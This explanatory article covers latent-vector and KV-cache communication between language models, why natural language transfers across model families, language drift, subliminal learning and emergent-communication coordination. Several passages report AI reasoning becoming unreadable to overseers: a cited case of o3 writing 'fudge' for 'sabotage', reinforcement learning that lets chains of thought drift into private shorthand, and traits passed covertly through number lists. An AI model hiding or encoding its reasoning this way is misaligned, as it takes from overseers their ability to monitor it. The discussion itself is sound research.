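# Why learned latent communication codes fail between different families of neural models

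## What do language models exchange when they communicate without text?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. When engineers connect several of them into one system, the models usually exchange text. For example, one model writes a plan, a second criticises it, and a third carries it out. Since about 2023, researchers have also tried replacing the text with numbers that one model has computed internally, which they insert directly into another model's computation. A message of this kind is called a latent message. The model that produces it is the sender, and the model that uses it is the receiver.

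Almost any two language models can communicate through text, but latent messages mostly work only between copies of one model or between models trained together. A model from another family usually cannot use them until someone trains a translator between the two. A family here means one developer's line of models, such as Qwen3 or Llama 3, that share an architecture, a rule for splitting text, and much the same training recipe. Latent messages usually fail between families because of what the numbers in them are and how a model computes those numbers.

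### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar layers. In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, Ramesh and Li (2025) gave one model the sentence "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens", then asked another which country Alice was in.

A tokenizer first cuts the sentence into tokens, the units in the model's vocabulary. Short common words stay whole, but "Acropolis" may break into two or three pieces, and two tokenizers may break it differently. The model then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers called an embedding, which has 3,072 numbers in LLaMA-3.2-3B and 4,096 in LLaMA-3.1-8B. At this point, the embedding for "Athens" is still the same in every sentence.

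Each layer updates every token's vector in two stages. In the first, called attention, the model multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and the closer the match, the more of the matching token's value the model adds to the vector. The second stage transforms each vector separately, and the result is the token's hidden state after that layer. According to earlier work that Ramesh and Li cite, by around the middle layers the hidden state for a name also holds facts about the thing named, so the state at "Acropolis" may already contain something like "in Greece". Nearer the top, the states come to represent mainly the next word.

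After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by an output matrix to get one score for each entry in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The system picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It stores the keys and values of every token at every layer in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Later tokens can access the earlier text only through this cache, so a copy of it is enough for the same model to continue from where it stopped.

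### Two routes for a message

If the first model sends the news about Alice as text, it has to generate the message one token at a time, running through all its layers for each token. The receiver's tokenizer then splits the message into tokens again, and the receiver computes its own embeddings, hidden states and cache. As *KVMARK* (2026) points out, the receiver uses none of the sender's internal representations.

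In latent communication, the sender's internal numbers go directly into the receiver. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a review of the field, sorts most methods by which numbers they send. Embeddings go in at the receiver's input, where words normally would. Hidden states usually go in at a later layer. A KV cache goes into the receiver's own cache, where attention can reach it.

One motive for communicating without text is speed. By Ramesh and Li's count, a text message of M tokens requires M runs of the sender and adds M tokens to the receiver's input, while a single hidden state requires only part of one run and adds no tokens. The other motive is to preserve information that is lost when the system picks one token. In *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023) show LLaMA-2-70B writing "9" in a calculation where the right digit was "6". The model's probabilities included "6",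 but the text that reached the other model contained only the "9".

### Embeddings, hidden states and caches

Pham and colleagues proposed a remedy, CIPHER, in which the sender averages the embeddings of the whole vocabulary at each step, weighted by each token's probability, instead of picking one token. If "9" has a probability of 0.5 and "6" has 0.4, the resulting vector is 0.5 times the embedding of "9" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "6", plus small shares of the other tokens' embeddings. This vector becomes the sender's next input, and the finished sequence of vectors goes into the receiver's prompt. The average has the advantage of staying within the region spanned by the embeddings of real tokens, which are the only inputs a language model receives in training.

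Two copies of LLaMA2-70B that debated over three rounds using CIPHER got 85.0% of a set of arithmetic problems right, against 81.1% when they debated in text. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they got 66.0% with CIPHER and 64.8% in text. Each set had 200 test questions, so the gaps are about eight questions and two or three, and the second is weak evidence. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that used averaged vectors only where the sender's probabilities were spread over several tokens, and ordinary tokens elsewhere. This did about as well as full CIPHER, while the reverse arrangement did far worse, as one would expect if the benefit comes from preserving the alternative tokens. The method saves no computation, since the sender still produces one vector for every token it would have written. It also requires a shared vocabulary, because a model can't use a probability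 for entry 5,000 if its own entry 5,000 is a different piece of text.

Ramesh and Li took the message from a higher layer. They ran the sender on its prompt up to a chosen layer and took the last token's hidden state. They stopped the receiver at a chosen layer, combined the sender's state with the receiver's last-token state, and let the receiver finish. They tried three ways to combine the two states: adding them, averaging them, and replacing the receiver's state with the sender's. The table gives the percentage accuracy in the Alice game over 100 prompts, with two copies of the same model as sender and receiver.

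| What the receiver had to go on | LLaMA-3.2-3B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Its own question only | 0 | 2 |
| A text message | 69 | 77 |
| The sum of the two states | 34 | 71 |
| The average of the two states | 36 | 70 |
| The sender's state in place of its own | 78 | 83 |
| Both prompts, as text, in one model | 84 | 86 |

Replacing the receiver's vector with the sender's worked best. Addition, which Liu's review gives as the example of this method, did worse than text. Ramesh and Li suspect that a sum, at about twice the usual length, falls outside the range of vectors that the receiver's next layer can handle, while a replacement is a normal vector for a copy of the same model. Replacement loses little of the receiver's information, because the receiver keeps its states for the earlier words of the question.

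These scores slightly overstate the method's performance, because the layer used, the 26th in both models, was chosen by searching over pairs of layers on the same two games that supplied the scores. The paper's headline gain over text, "up to 27.0%" with less than a quarter of the computation, corresponds to a rise from 37% to 47% on 100 formal logic questions, with the 3B model as sender and the 8B model as receiver. On GSM8K, the same pair scored 64% with the method and 75% when debating in text.

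The largest messages are key-value caches. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system built mainly on Qwen3 models in which a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in turn. Only the solver writes text. Each of the others processes its prompt and then runs for up to 80 more steps, feeding its last-layer hidden state back in as the next input. The system then copies the keys and values from all of that agent's layers and puts them in front of the next agent's own, so the next agent processes them as if they were an earlier part of its prompt.

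A model's last-layer hidden states differ from its own input embeddings, so Zou and colleagues multiply each hidden state by a matrix before feeding it back into the model. They calculate this matrix once from the model's input and output tables. The correction raised accuracy by 2.3 to 5.3% on three benchmarks. Even within a single model, then, the number formats at two places differ enough to reduce accuracy when left uncorrected.

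One proof of lossless handover between agents shows that an agent receiving another's key-value cache gives exactly the output it would have given if it had processed the earlier agent's inputs itself. The proof goes layer by layer. Attention depends only on the query, the keys and the values, and the keys and values are identical in both cases because "the cache was produced by the same model on the same inputs". This step fails if the agents run different models. *KVMARK* gives a looser practical condition, a shared architecture, which guarantees that the cache has the right dimensions for the receiver. Later systems still use a single model. For example, *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) runs all four of its agents on one model.

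On average LatentMAS ran about four times as fast as the same agents with text between them. The accuracy gain of 14.6% in the abstract is a comparison with a single model working alone. Against agents that exchange text, the average gain was 2.8% when they worked in a chain and 4.6% when several specialists reported to a summariser. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, the 14B model's lead over text in the chain was 66.7% to 63.3%, which is one problem. (Whether such gains depend on what the relayed cache contains is a separate question, which later audits took up.)

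Sending a cache can save time, but the cache grows with every token and every layer. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) describes the cache as the dominant part of the system's communication when agents pass it on whole. Liu states that a transfer saves time only if writing and re-reading the text would take longer than setting up the transfer, moving the bytes, converting them if necessary and inserting them. This condition is easy to meet on one graphics processor, but text can be faster over a slow network or with a short prompt.

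### How much a hidden state can carry

Papers on latent communication often compare a token with a hidden state by counting bits. A token chosen from a vocabulary of V entries conveys at most log₂ V bits, which is 15 to 17 bits for vocabularies of about 33,000 to 131,000 entries. A hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 40,960 bits. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) divides the hidden state's bits by the token's and gets a bandwidth ratio of about 2,700 to 1.

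The division compares a whole vector with a single token, but messages usually have many tokens, and a text of n tokens can carry up to n times log₂ V bits. A larger problem is that 40,960 bits is the vector's storage size, which is only an upper limit on the information it can carry. A model computes its hidden state deterministically from its prompt, so the state cannot take more different values than there are different prompts. The sentence about Alice has roughly ten tokens, so a hidden state computed from it can carry at most about 170 bits, whatever its width. A prompt would need some 2,400 tokens before the hidden state could carry 40,960 bits, even in principle.

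The usable capacity of a latent vector depends on how many values the receiver can tell apart. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives the capacity of a latent token as the number of effective coordinates times log₂ B, where B is the number of distinguishable values in each coordinate. The formula assumes that every combination of values can occur, and it doesn't specify either quantity. In a theorem about the expressiveness of latent thoughts, Zou and colleagues assume that every coordinate counts and that each takes one of three values, representing a meaning that is present, absent or reversed. For the 2,560 numbers of Qwen3-4B, that gives about 4,060 bits, a tenth of the raw figure for a vector of the same width. From this assumption, they calculate that a latent step can be 235.7 times as efficient as a token. The measured speed-up was about fourfold.

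*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) ran 262,144 sentences through Llama 3.2-1B and estimated the entropy of its hidden states (roughly, how many bits it takes to tell them apart) at the first token, the second, the fourth and so on up to the 1,024th. At each layer, the estimate rose with the amount of preceding text and then levelled off. The level depends on the autoencoder, the auxiliary network that turns each state into a binary code, so it is not an exact measure of capacity. But the levelling off suggests that a hidden state stops absorbing more detail before it runs out of raw bits.

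In the Alice game, the receiver has to name one of about two hundred countries. That takes fewer than eight bits, which a single token can carry, so channel width cannot explain why text scored 69% and a transplanted hidden state scored 78%. Either the sender's text left out relevant information or the receiver used it poorly. A message helps only if it changes the receiver's output in the right direction, and this depends on the receiver as much as on the message. Liu warns that a bigger cache can hold more and still do harm if its positions, layers or geometry do not match those of the receiving model.

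### Which models the methods assume

Most work in the field avoids a mismatch by using the same model to send and receive. Liu's review covers eighteen works available by 15 July 2026, and its table of alignment assumptions lists twelve of them, including CIPHER and Ramesh and Li's method, under "None (same model assumed)". The table lists three more, including LatentMAS, under a learned projection between models with the same backbone. Only two, Vision Wormhole and Mixture of Thoughts, are listed as methods for models with different architectures, and both train extra components to connect the models. The remaining work is a survey.

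These labels are simplified. Pham and colleagues also ran CIPHER between LLaMA-65B and LLaMA2-70B, which have the same tokenizer but different embedding tables, by computing the average with the receiver's embeddings. Ramesh and Li included a few pairs from different families. LatentMAS has no learned projection. Its matrix comes from a formula and connects a model's output side to its own input side, so by that description it belongs with the twelve.

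## Why does natural language work between model families, and when does it fail?

Two copies of one model can use each other's caches, so the pair is interoperable. Portability is instead a property of a code, which is portable if it works with models that nobody prepared for it. A learned protocol is a code whose meanings come from the training of particular models rather than from a public convention. It can work well for one pair and be useless to every other model. Four tests show where a learned protocol differs from English.

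| Does the code work... | English | A typical learned protocol |
|---|---|---|
| with a partner the sender did not train with? | Yes | Rarely |
| with a model from an unseen family? | Yes, with some loss | Not without a translator |
| without training for that pair? | Yes | No, because the training supplies the meanings |
| after one side receives an update? | Mostly, though word use can shift | Not reliably |

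Some latent methods pass only some of the tests. LatentMAS copies a cache between two instances of one model without any training for the pair, so it passes the third test. Its proof that nothing is lost assumes a single model, so the proof doesn't cover the second test. That assumption breaks if a developer then fine-tunes the receiver but not the sender, so LatentMAS may also fail the fourth test. A translator can connect two families, but only if someone trains it to do so.

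### Why text passes between families

The word "Athens" has a standard spelling and digital encoding that don't belong to any particular model, and anyone can look up what people mean by it. Developers train their models on large collections of human writing that overlap heavily, so Qwen3 and Llama 3 have both processed many sentences that place Athens in Greece. The two models can therefore use the word similarly without being trained together. Using English still depends on training, but each model gets that training once, against a common standard, instead of once for every partner.

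Text also works between model families because the receiver computes its own vectors from it, so it doesn't matter if the sender cut "Acropolis" into different pieces or used longer vectors. Shuffling the order of the numbers in all of the sender's internal vectors, and rearranging its weights to match, would leave its output text exactly the same, but a model that received its hidden states would get scrambled input.

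Text loses some of the sender's information, as described earlier. A sampled "9", for example, doesn't show that the sender also considered "6". Text can also be ambiguous. Liu suggests that latent channels avoid misunderstandings over terminology because they stay within the agents' own representations. That is plausible for two copies of one model, but models from different families have different representations, so their vectors must be matched instead of their words, and no dictionary exists for that. Liu recommends natural language where different organisations' systems must work together.

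### What agent protocols leave to language

Engineers have standardised much of how agents exchange these messages. In *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026) compare nine open-source protocols that connect a language-model agent to tools or to other agents, and define a protocol as a set of rules for the format, sequence and meaning of messages. Current protocols specify format and sequence much more tightly than meaning.

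Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects a model to tools and data. An application runs an MCP client, which connects to servers that offer tools, documents or prompts. A tool may require a fixed set of typed variables, such as a date and a city, which defines the format of a valid request. But the model works out what the tool is for from a description in its prompt, so it still has to interpret ordinary language.

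Google's Agent to Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents find each other and exchange messages. Each agent publishes a structured description of itself, called an Agent Card, at a standard address on its domain or in a registry. Agents then exchange text, files and structured data within a task that keeps its state between messages. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to "flag high-risk cases". If the agent sending this instruction over A2A counts any concern as high-risk and the agent receiving it counts only severe ones, the system will fail even though every message arrives intact, because the receiving agent won't flag the milder cases.

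Older standards also separated the format of a message from its content. KQML, from the early 1990s, gave software agents a set of message types such as "ask" and "tell". Its successor, the FIPA Agent Communication Language, added a formal structure with fields for sender, receiver and content, but what went into the content field was a separate matter. Sander and colleagues' categories for what today's protocols carry cover text and structured data, but not hidden states or caches. An agent could presumably attach a cache as a file, but the protocol would not help a receiver from another model family use it.

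Agora, a protocol from researchers at Oxford, relies explicitly on natural language. Two agents start in plain English and agree on a Protocol Document, a plain-text description of everything an agent must know to follow a narrower format. Negotiating the format uses tokens and takes time, but switching to it saves effort on repeated exchanges. A third agent can join by reading the document, which would not be possible if the code existed only in the weights of the first two models.

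### When two models use one word differently

Even two models that share a starting point may come to use "high-risk" to mean different things. Schoenegger and colleagues list fine-tuning, different system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) and independent updates as causes. These causes are relevant to the fourth test, where English is weakest.

Their remedy is to measure agreement one term at a time. Both agents see the same events and judge whether the term applies to each. The procedure counts contradictions, where one agent says yes and the other says no, and computes an upper confidence bound on the true contradiction rate. A term enters the shared vocabulary only if this bound is below a chosen threshold and both agents give definite verdicts on enough of the same events. With a 5% threshold and 95% confidence, even two agents that never contradict each other need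 52 comparisons. The procedure uses only the agents' behaviour, so their internal representations can differ to any degree.

In simulations with six colour terms, Schoenegger and colleagues compared agents that used every term with agents that kept to the certified ones.

| How far the two agents' meanings differed | Disagreement using all terms | Disagreement using certified terms | Terms certified, of 6 |
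|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, with random noise | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| Moderately | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| Randomly assigned | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

The method gains this safety by shrinking the shared vocabulary. Even agents with identical meanings lost about two of their six words, and agents with random meanings ended with no shared words in 95 of 100 runs. Certificates can also become outdated. When the experimenters changed one agent's meanings partway through a run without updating the approved list, disagreement on supposedly safe terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Retesting removed the affected term and brought the rate back to about 2%. The method cut disagreement by 51% when fine-tuned language models moderated content, a more realistic setting than colour words.

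### Text that models optimise for each other

Fine-tuning on a new topic shifts meanings as a side effect, but training models to succeed together puts direct pressure on their language. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) explains that when the channel is limited or its use is penalized, agents get more reward by sending only the distinctions their partner needs. Ordinary grammar and meanings survive only if the training rewards them. Researchers call the resulting movement away from human usage "language drift".

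An early demonstration, *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), used a translation game in which agents passed a meaning from an input through an intermediate text to an output. All three were supposed to mean the same thing, so the experimenters could measure how far the intermediate text had drifted. When the reward depended only on successful communication, the text became repetitive. When the reward also included a language model's score for natural-sounding text, the syntax held up better, but the meaning still drifted and the text overused common grammatical words. Adding a training term that tied the text to images of what it described preserved both form and meaning best. It also gave the best communication performance, so in this game at least, the agents did not need a private code to communicate well.

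*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020), a similar experiment with image captions, found that a captioning model stopped producing grammatical sentences when it was trained on reward with nothing to keep it close to the original model. Continuing to train it on captions alongside the reward mostly prevented this, though it occasionally repeated a word. The experiment measured the damage using the probability that a separate language model assigned to each message.

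Such a fluency measure can miss the change that matters most for portability. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review, distinguishes structural drift (in form) and semantic drift (in meaning) from pragmatic drift, in which a speaker and a listener adapt to each other until the speaker relies on an interpretation that a human would no longer give. The message may be a well-formed English sentence that only one listener interprets as intended. Something similar can happen inside a single model. Schoenegger and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's o3 consistently wrote "fudge" in its reasoning where it meant "sabotage".

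That reasoning is a chain of thought, the text a model writes before its final answer. Developers now train much of it by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which in its simplest form pays only for a correct final answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, analyse what this permits. They define the drift of a model π as

LD(π) = E over prompts x of KL( P_human(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ),

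where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL becomes large when the model gives very little probability to things people would write. The expected reward depends only on the total probability of the right answer, summed over every chain of thought that could precede it. A model can therefore replace all its reasoning with private shorthand and lose no reward as long as the answers stay right, and Sullivan and Koller prove that the drift has no upper limit. Imitating a fixed set of written examples does impose a limit, because a model that stopped giving probability to the examples would do worse at the training task.

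Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the achievable reward, and conclude that readable reasoning may reduce performance. The proof supports a weaker conclusion, because it assumes people give every wrong answer some of the time. Under that assumption, a model that approaches certainty about the right answer diverges from people without limit, even if each sentence of its reasoning is plain English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, but still count it as drift. They add that on problems people usually get wrong, a model that kept human-looking reasoning but reached correct answers would have to be using the words in a new sense. This is a fair argument about hard problems, but it doesn't establish how much drift a given task requires.

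In Sullivan and Koller's experiments, drift appeared particularly on tasks where training could not just draw out something the starting model already did. Models trained in separate runs from the same starting model, on the same data, also developed different linguistic habits. Sullivan and Koller suggest that a model may therefore be unable to follow another's reasoning even if both were trained on the same tasks.

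### Can one model use another's reasoning?

So far, models from other families follow reasoning written in natural language well. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four weaker models the reasoning of three stronger ones. The stronger models were two versions of Qwen3-4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The weaker ones were two small Qwen3 models, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and SmolLM3-3B. Eight of the twelve pairs combined different families. On problems from AIME, a mathematics contest, the weaker models alone scored between 16% and 46% and the stronger ones between 70% and 84%. With the full reasoning, the weaker models came within 0.17 percentage points, on average, of the models that supplied it. The average gap with full reasoning was 0.46 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and 3.63 on the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic.

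Part of this success seems to come from copying, which demands little of a shared language. An AIME answer is a whole number, and the provider usually states it before the end of its reasoning. Cheng and colleagues cut each chain of thought into ten pieces and revealed them cumulatively to the receiver. When the receiver had to answer at once, 94.5% of its first correct AIME answers came once the number had appeared, which suggests that it was mostly copying. When it could continue reasoning, 88% of its first correct answers came before the number appeared. It could perhaps have solved some of those problems alone, but its accuracy also rose as it received more of the text, so the partial reasoning was helping.

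Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, dealt with copying another way, by having a separate model delete explicit answers from the reasoning. When several models were then given the same text, their agreement on 100 medical calculations rose from 25% to 66%, though some of the extra agreement was on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B got 43% right with its own reasoning but 24% with that of a weaker 1.5-billion-parameter model, while OpenThinker-7B went from 24% to 44% when it received GPT-OSS-20B's. The receivers were plainly using the text, whether it helped or hurt their accuracy. However, at least three of the five models belong to the Qwen line or derive from it, so the test covers at most three families.

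Reasoning written in natural language still transfers less well between model families than within one. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) reports that Qwen3-0.6B gained from partial reasoning by GPT-OSS-20B, but reasoning transferred better from a larger Qwen3. In *CoT-X* (2025), which paired eight DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 variants, transfer was also stronger within a family. Across families, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning helped Qwen3 more than Qwen3's helped DeepSeek-R1.

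The text's usefulness also depends on how the sender writes. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave partial reasoning from twelve open models to two small models from other families, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. They measured usefulness as the small models' accuracy, averaged over all the cut-off points. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the twelve at solving the problems, but its reasoning ranked eleventh for usefulness. The correlation between accuracy and usefulness was negative but modest, at −0.39. Kimi-K2-Thinking, third in accuracy, ranked first for usefulness and DeepSeek-R1 ranked third, so the abstract's claim that the highest-performing models rank lowest is too strong.

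Ranking the source models by how useful their reasoning was to each of the two small models gave similar orders, with a correlation of 0.90. This matters more for portability, because it means that how easy the reasoning was to follow depended largely on the text and not on which of the two models received it, as one would expect of a public code. Terse reasoning may be hard to follow mainly because a strong model can skip steps that a weak one needs, much as an expert's notes can be correct English and still not help a beginner, and private meanings may have little to do with it.

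### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In these experiments, a receiver gets a message in its prompt and uses the message's meaning. A model trained on enough of another model's text can also pick up something the text doesn't express. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the procedure in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, had it continue lists of random numbers, and kept only properly formatted numbers. Then they fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of these continuations and asked for its favourite animal. They trained a control student on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction.

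The effect can be large. In a variant with politicians, Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers after training on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher, compared with 0.06% for the control. The effect was smaller in Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. Teacher and student shared a base model in all these tests, so the Ministral result shows that a common base does not guarantee the effect, but it provides no evidence about transfer between families.

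Cloud and colleagues had linked subliminal learning to that common base. In their theory, when teacher and student start from the same weights, training on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in the direction the teacher's had moved, whatever the outputs are about. They found no transfer between models with independent starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, now report that transfer does not strictly require shared starting weights, a shared training corpus or a shared architecture. Their main figure is transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, though it needs some explanation.

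In those 30 pairs, the student wrote the text itself, rather than learning from text the teacher had written, and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The models needed compatible tokenizers, and for pairs from different families the training used only the token numbers on which both tokenizers agreed. These probabilities give the student far more information than text does, including the probability the teacher assigns to the word "bear" at each position. In a related experiment that used only the teacher's top-ranked tokens, removing the names of animals sharply reduced the transfer. Many of the 30 pairs combined different sizes of Pythia or successive generations of Qwen, and the pairs that crossed developers combined Pythia with AMD's OLMo model.

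Tang and colleagues also ran the original kind of test, in which the teacher wrote number lists. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of the students came to prefer the target animal more strongly than any control student did, and the typical gain among them was 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, only 14% of students did, with a typical gain of 2.5 points. That is still more students than chance alone would produce, so the effect is real but weak. The strongest cross-model results for Pythia often required training so long that it damaged the student's general language ability.

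The same list of numbers thus has two kinds of content. Any model that can read has access to the digits. The trace of the teacher's preference behaves more like a private code, strong between copies and faint between families, but it is not a message. In one test, Tang and colleagues replaced every number with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher had used each number at the start of its lists, and between 40% and 92% of the effect survived in Pythia. Earlier work on larger models found that similar scrambling removed most of the effect. The student also does not reliably acquire the teacher's own preference. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that a teacher preferring emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75% of the paper's 900 comparisons, all between models with the same starting weights,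 some other trait gained more than the teacher's own.

The student acquires the preference because training on thousands of examples changes its weights. A receiver in a multi-agent system normally keeps its weights fixed and has to use each message as it arrives.

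## Why do agents that invent a code together fail with strangers?

Language models learn from human text, so even their private shorthand starts out as English. Emergent communication researchers instead start with agents, usually small neural networks, that have no language. They give the agents a channel whose symbols have no preset meaning, reward them for completing a task together, and study the code that develops. The agents often learn to use their code almost perfectly, but *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces* (2021) points out that people and separately trained agents often can't understand it.

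### Four items, four symbols, 24 codes

A common task is the referential game, a modern form of a signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A sender sees an item, such as a picture of a dog, and sends a symbol. A receiver gets the symbol and picks an item from a set of candidates. If it picks the item the sender saw, both agents earn a reward. At first both act more or less at random. When the sender happens to send symbol 3 for the dog and the receiver picks the dog, training makes both choices more likely, and after many rounds symbol 3 stands for the dog.

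Suppose there are four equally likely items (a dog, a boat, a key and a tree) and four symbols. A perfect code gives each item its own symbol. There are four choices for the dog, then three for the boat, two for the key and one for the tree, which makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 perfect codes, or n! for n items and n symbols. All 24 earn the same reward, because if both agents swap their symbols for "dog" and "boat", they still succeed every time. The code a pair learns depends on accidents such as its random starting weights.

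If all codes for n items are equally likely, a sender from one trained pair and a receiver from another match on any given item with probability 1/n, so their expected accuracy is also 1/n. For four items that is 25%, the same as guessing. Individual pairings vary: of the 24 codes the receiver might have, 9 match the sender's on no item, 8 on one, 6 on two, and 1 on all four. With ten items there are 3,628,800 codes and the expected accuracy is 10%. Longer training doesn't help, since each agent already scores 100% with its own partner.

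Self-play tests an agent with the partner it trained with, and cross-play tests it with a partner from a separate training run. Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, ran both tests on a game with three items and five symbols. Their six agents scored perfectly in self-play but averaged 39% in 30 pairings of strangers, compared with 33% for guessing.

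### Choosing what a stranger would also choose

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reports the same failure in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and exchange limited hints. Agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 points with their training partners but 2.52 with other agents trained by the same method. In one mismatch, an agent hinted at a certain colour to make its partner discard its first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play its second.

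Zero-shot coordination is the general problem in which agents trained apart must cooperate at their first meeting, without any chance to study each other. In a game that illustrates it, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn points only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained together settle on one of the nine because those are worth more. Two strangers who do the same will match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They would do better to pull the 0.9-point lever, the only one that both can single out.

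Other-play, the training method that Hu and colleagues propose, leads agents to this choice. Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of strategies π¹ and π² with the highest expected reward J(π¹, π²). Other-play instead maximises

E over relabellings φ of J(π¹, φ(π²)),

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged. In Hanabi, φ shuffles the five colours, which the rules treat alike. An agent can then no longer profit from a convention tied to one particular colour. This raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. An extra training task, in which agents also learned to predict whether their own cards were playable, gave 17.65 without other-play and 22.07 with it.

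Other-play assumes that the designer knows the game's symmetries and that the stranger also trained with other-play. A stranger trained by ordinary self-play would still pull one of the nine levers. Other-play also doesn't help in the plain referential game, where all symbols are interchangeable. If the symbols are randomly relabelled between sender and receiver, a single symbol carries no information about the target, and the receiver can only guess. Strangers can agree on a code only if something outside it distinguishes some symbols from others.

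### Cheap messages for common meanings

One candidate is the energy a message uses. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (Bullard, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) changed the referential game so that each message used some energy and some meanings came up more often than others, in the proportions 44%, 22%, 15%, 11% and 9%. To save energy, agents should give the most common meaning the message that uses the least energy, the next most common meaning the message that uses the next least, and so on. Two strangers can each work this out alone, much as they can both single out the odd lever.

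The game had five meanings and came in two versions. One had ten messages, each with a different cost. The other had 17 messages. One of these had the lowest cost, and the other 16 formed four groups of four, with equal costs within each group. The table gives the percentage success rate, averaged over ten pairs of agents. Always naming the most common meaning would succeed 44% of the time.

| Training | Self-play, 10 messages | Cross-play, 10 messages | Self-play, 17 messages | Cross-play, 17 messages |
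|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 88 | 42 | 95 | 24 |
| Self-play, best 10% of agents kept | 96 | 96 | 96 | 57 |
| Other-play, symmetries supplied | 96 | 96 | 93 | 93 |
| Quasi-equivalence discovery | 96 | 96 | 93 | 93 |

With ten messages there is only one best code, so ordinary self-play is enough if training finds it. With 17 messages, the n! problem returns on a smaller scale. A pair that minimises its costs should give the most common meaning the lowest-cost message and assign the other four meanings to the four next-lowest-cost messages, which it can do in 4! = 24 ways. Strangers would then agree on the most common meaning, which occurs 44% of the time, and on average on one of the other four. Their expected accuracy would be 44% plus a quarter of the remaining 56%, or 58%, very close to the 57% that the best self-play agents achieved. Unfiltered self-play agents scored only 24% with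 strangers, so the receivers would have done better to ignore the messages and always guess the most common meaning.

Quasi-equivalence discovery (QED) removes the remaining ambiguity without needing the symmetries in advance. It trains several pairs of agents and searches for relabellings that turn one pair's code into another's. If a relabelling fits well, the messages it swaps are probably interchangeable, so QED adds the relabelling to a list. It then trains new pairs by other-play with that list, and repeats the process until cross-play is as good as self-play. The resulting agents treat the four messages in a group as one and use a different energy level for each meaning. This uses slightly more energy but lets strangers understand the messages.

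The agents needed both changes to the game. When Bullard and colleagues made all messages free, QED's cross-play score fell to 27%. When they kept the costs but made the meanings equally common, it fell to 20%, which is chance for five meanings. So a stranger must face the same message costs and meaning frequencies, and must have trained by the same rule. All the agents in these tests also shared the same single-layer network design.

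An earlier experiment shows how much harder this is when messages are more complicated. In *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations*, Bullard, Meier and colleagues (2020) trained simulated robot arms with four joints to express ten meanings, such as "yes" and "turn left", through movement. None of the arms' training partners could immediately understand an unfamiliar arm. The experimenters then trained an outside observer on some of the arms and tested it on others, which is an easier test than understanding a stranger without that training. When the observer saw the whole movement, it got 30% right, slightly less than the 34% it would have got by always naming the most common meaning. When it received only the energy the movement used, it got 61%. The whole movement therefore contained information that strangers could share, but the observer did not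 find it among the other details. Training the arms to move with little effort before they learned to communicate raised the score from whole movements to 56%.

The arms were physically identical, so the same movement always used the same energy. A robot with longer arms or heavier joints would use different amounts. Latent messages also have no obvious equivalent of energy, because sending a vector takes the same effort whatever numbers it contains.

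### Agreeing on a code at the first meeting

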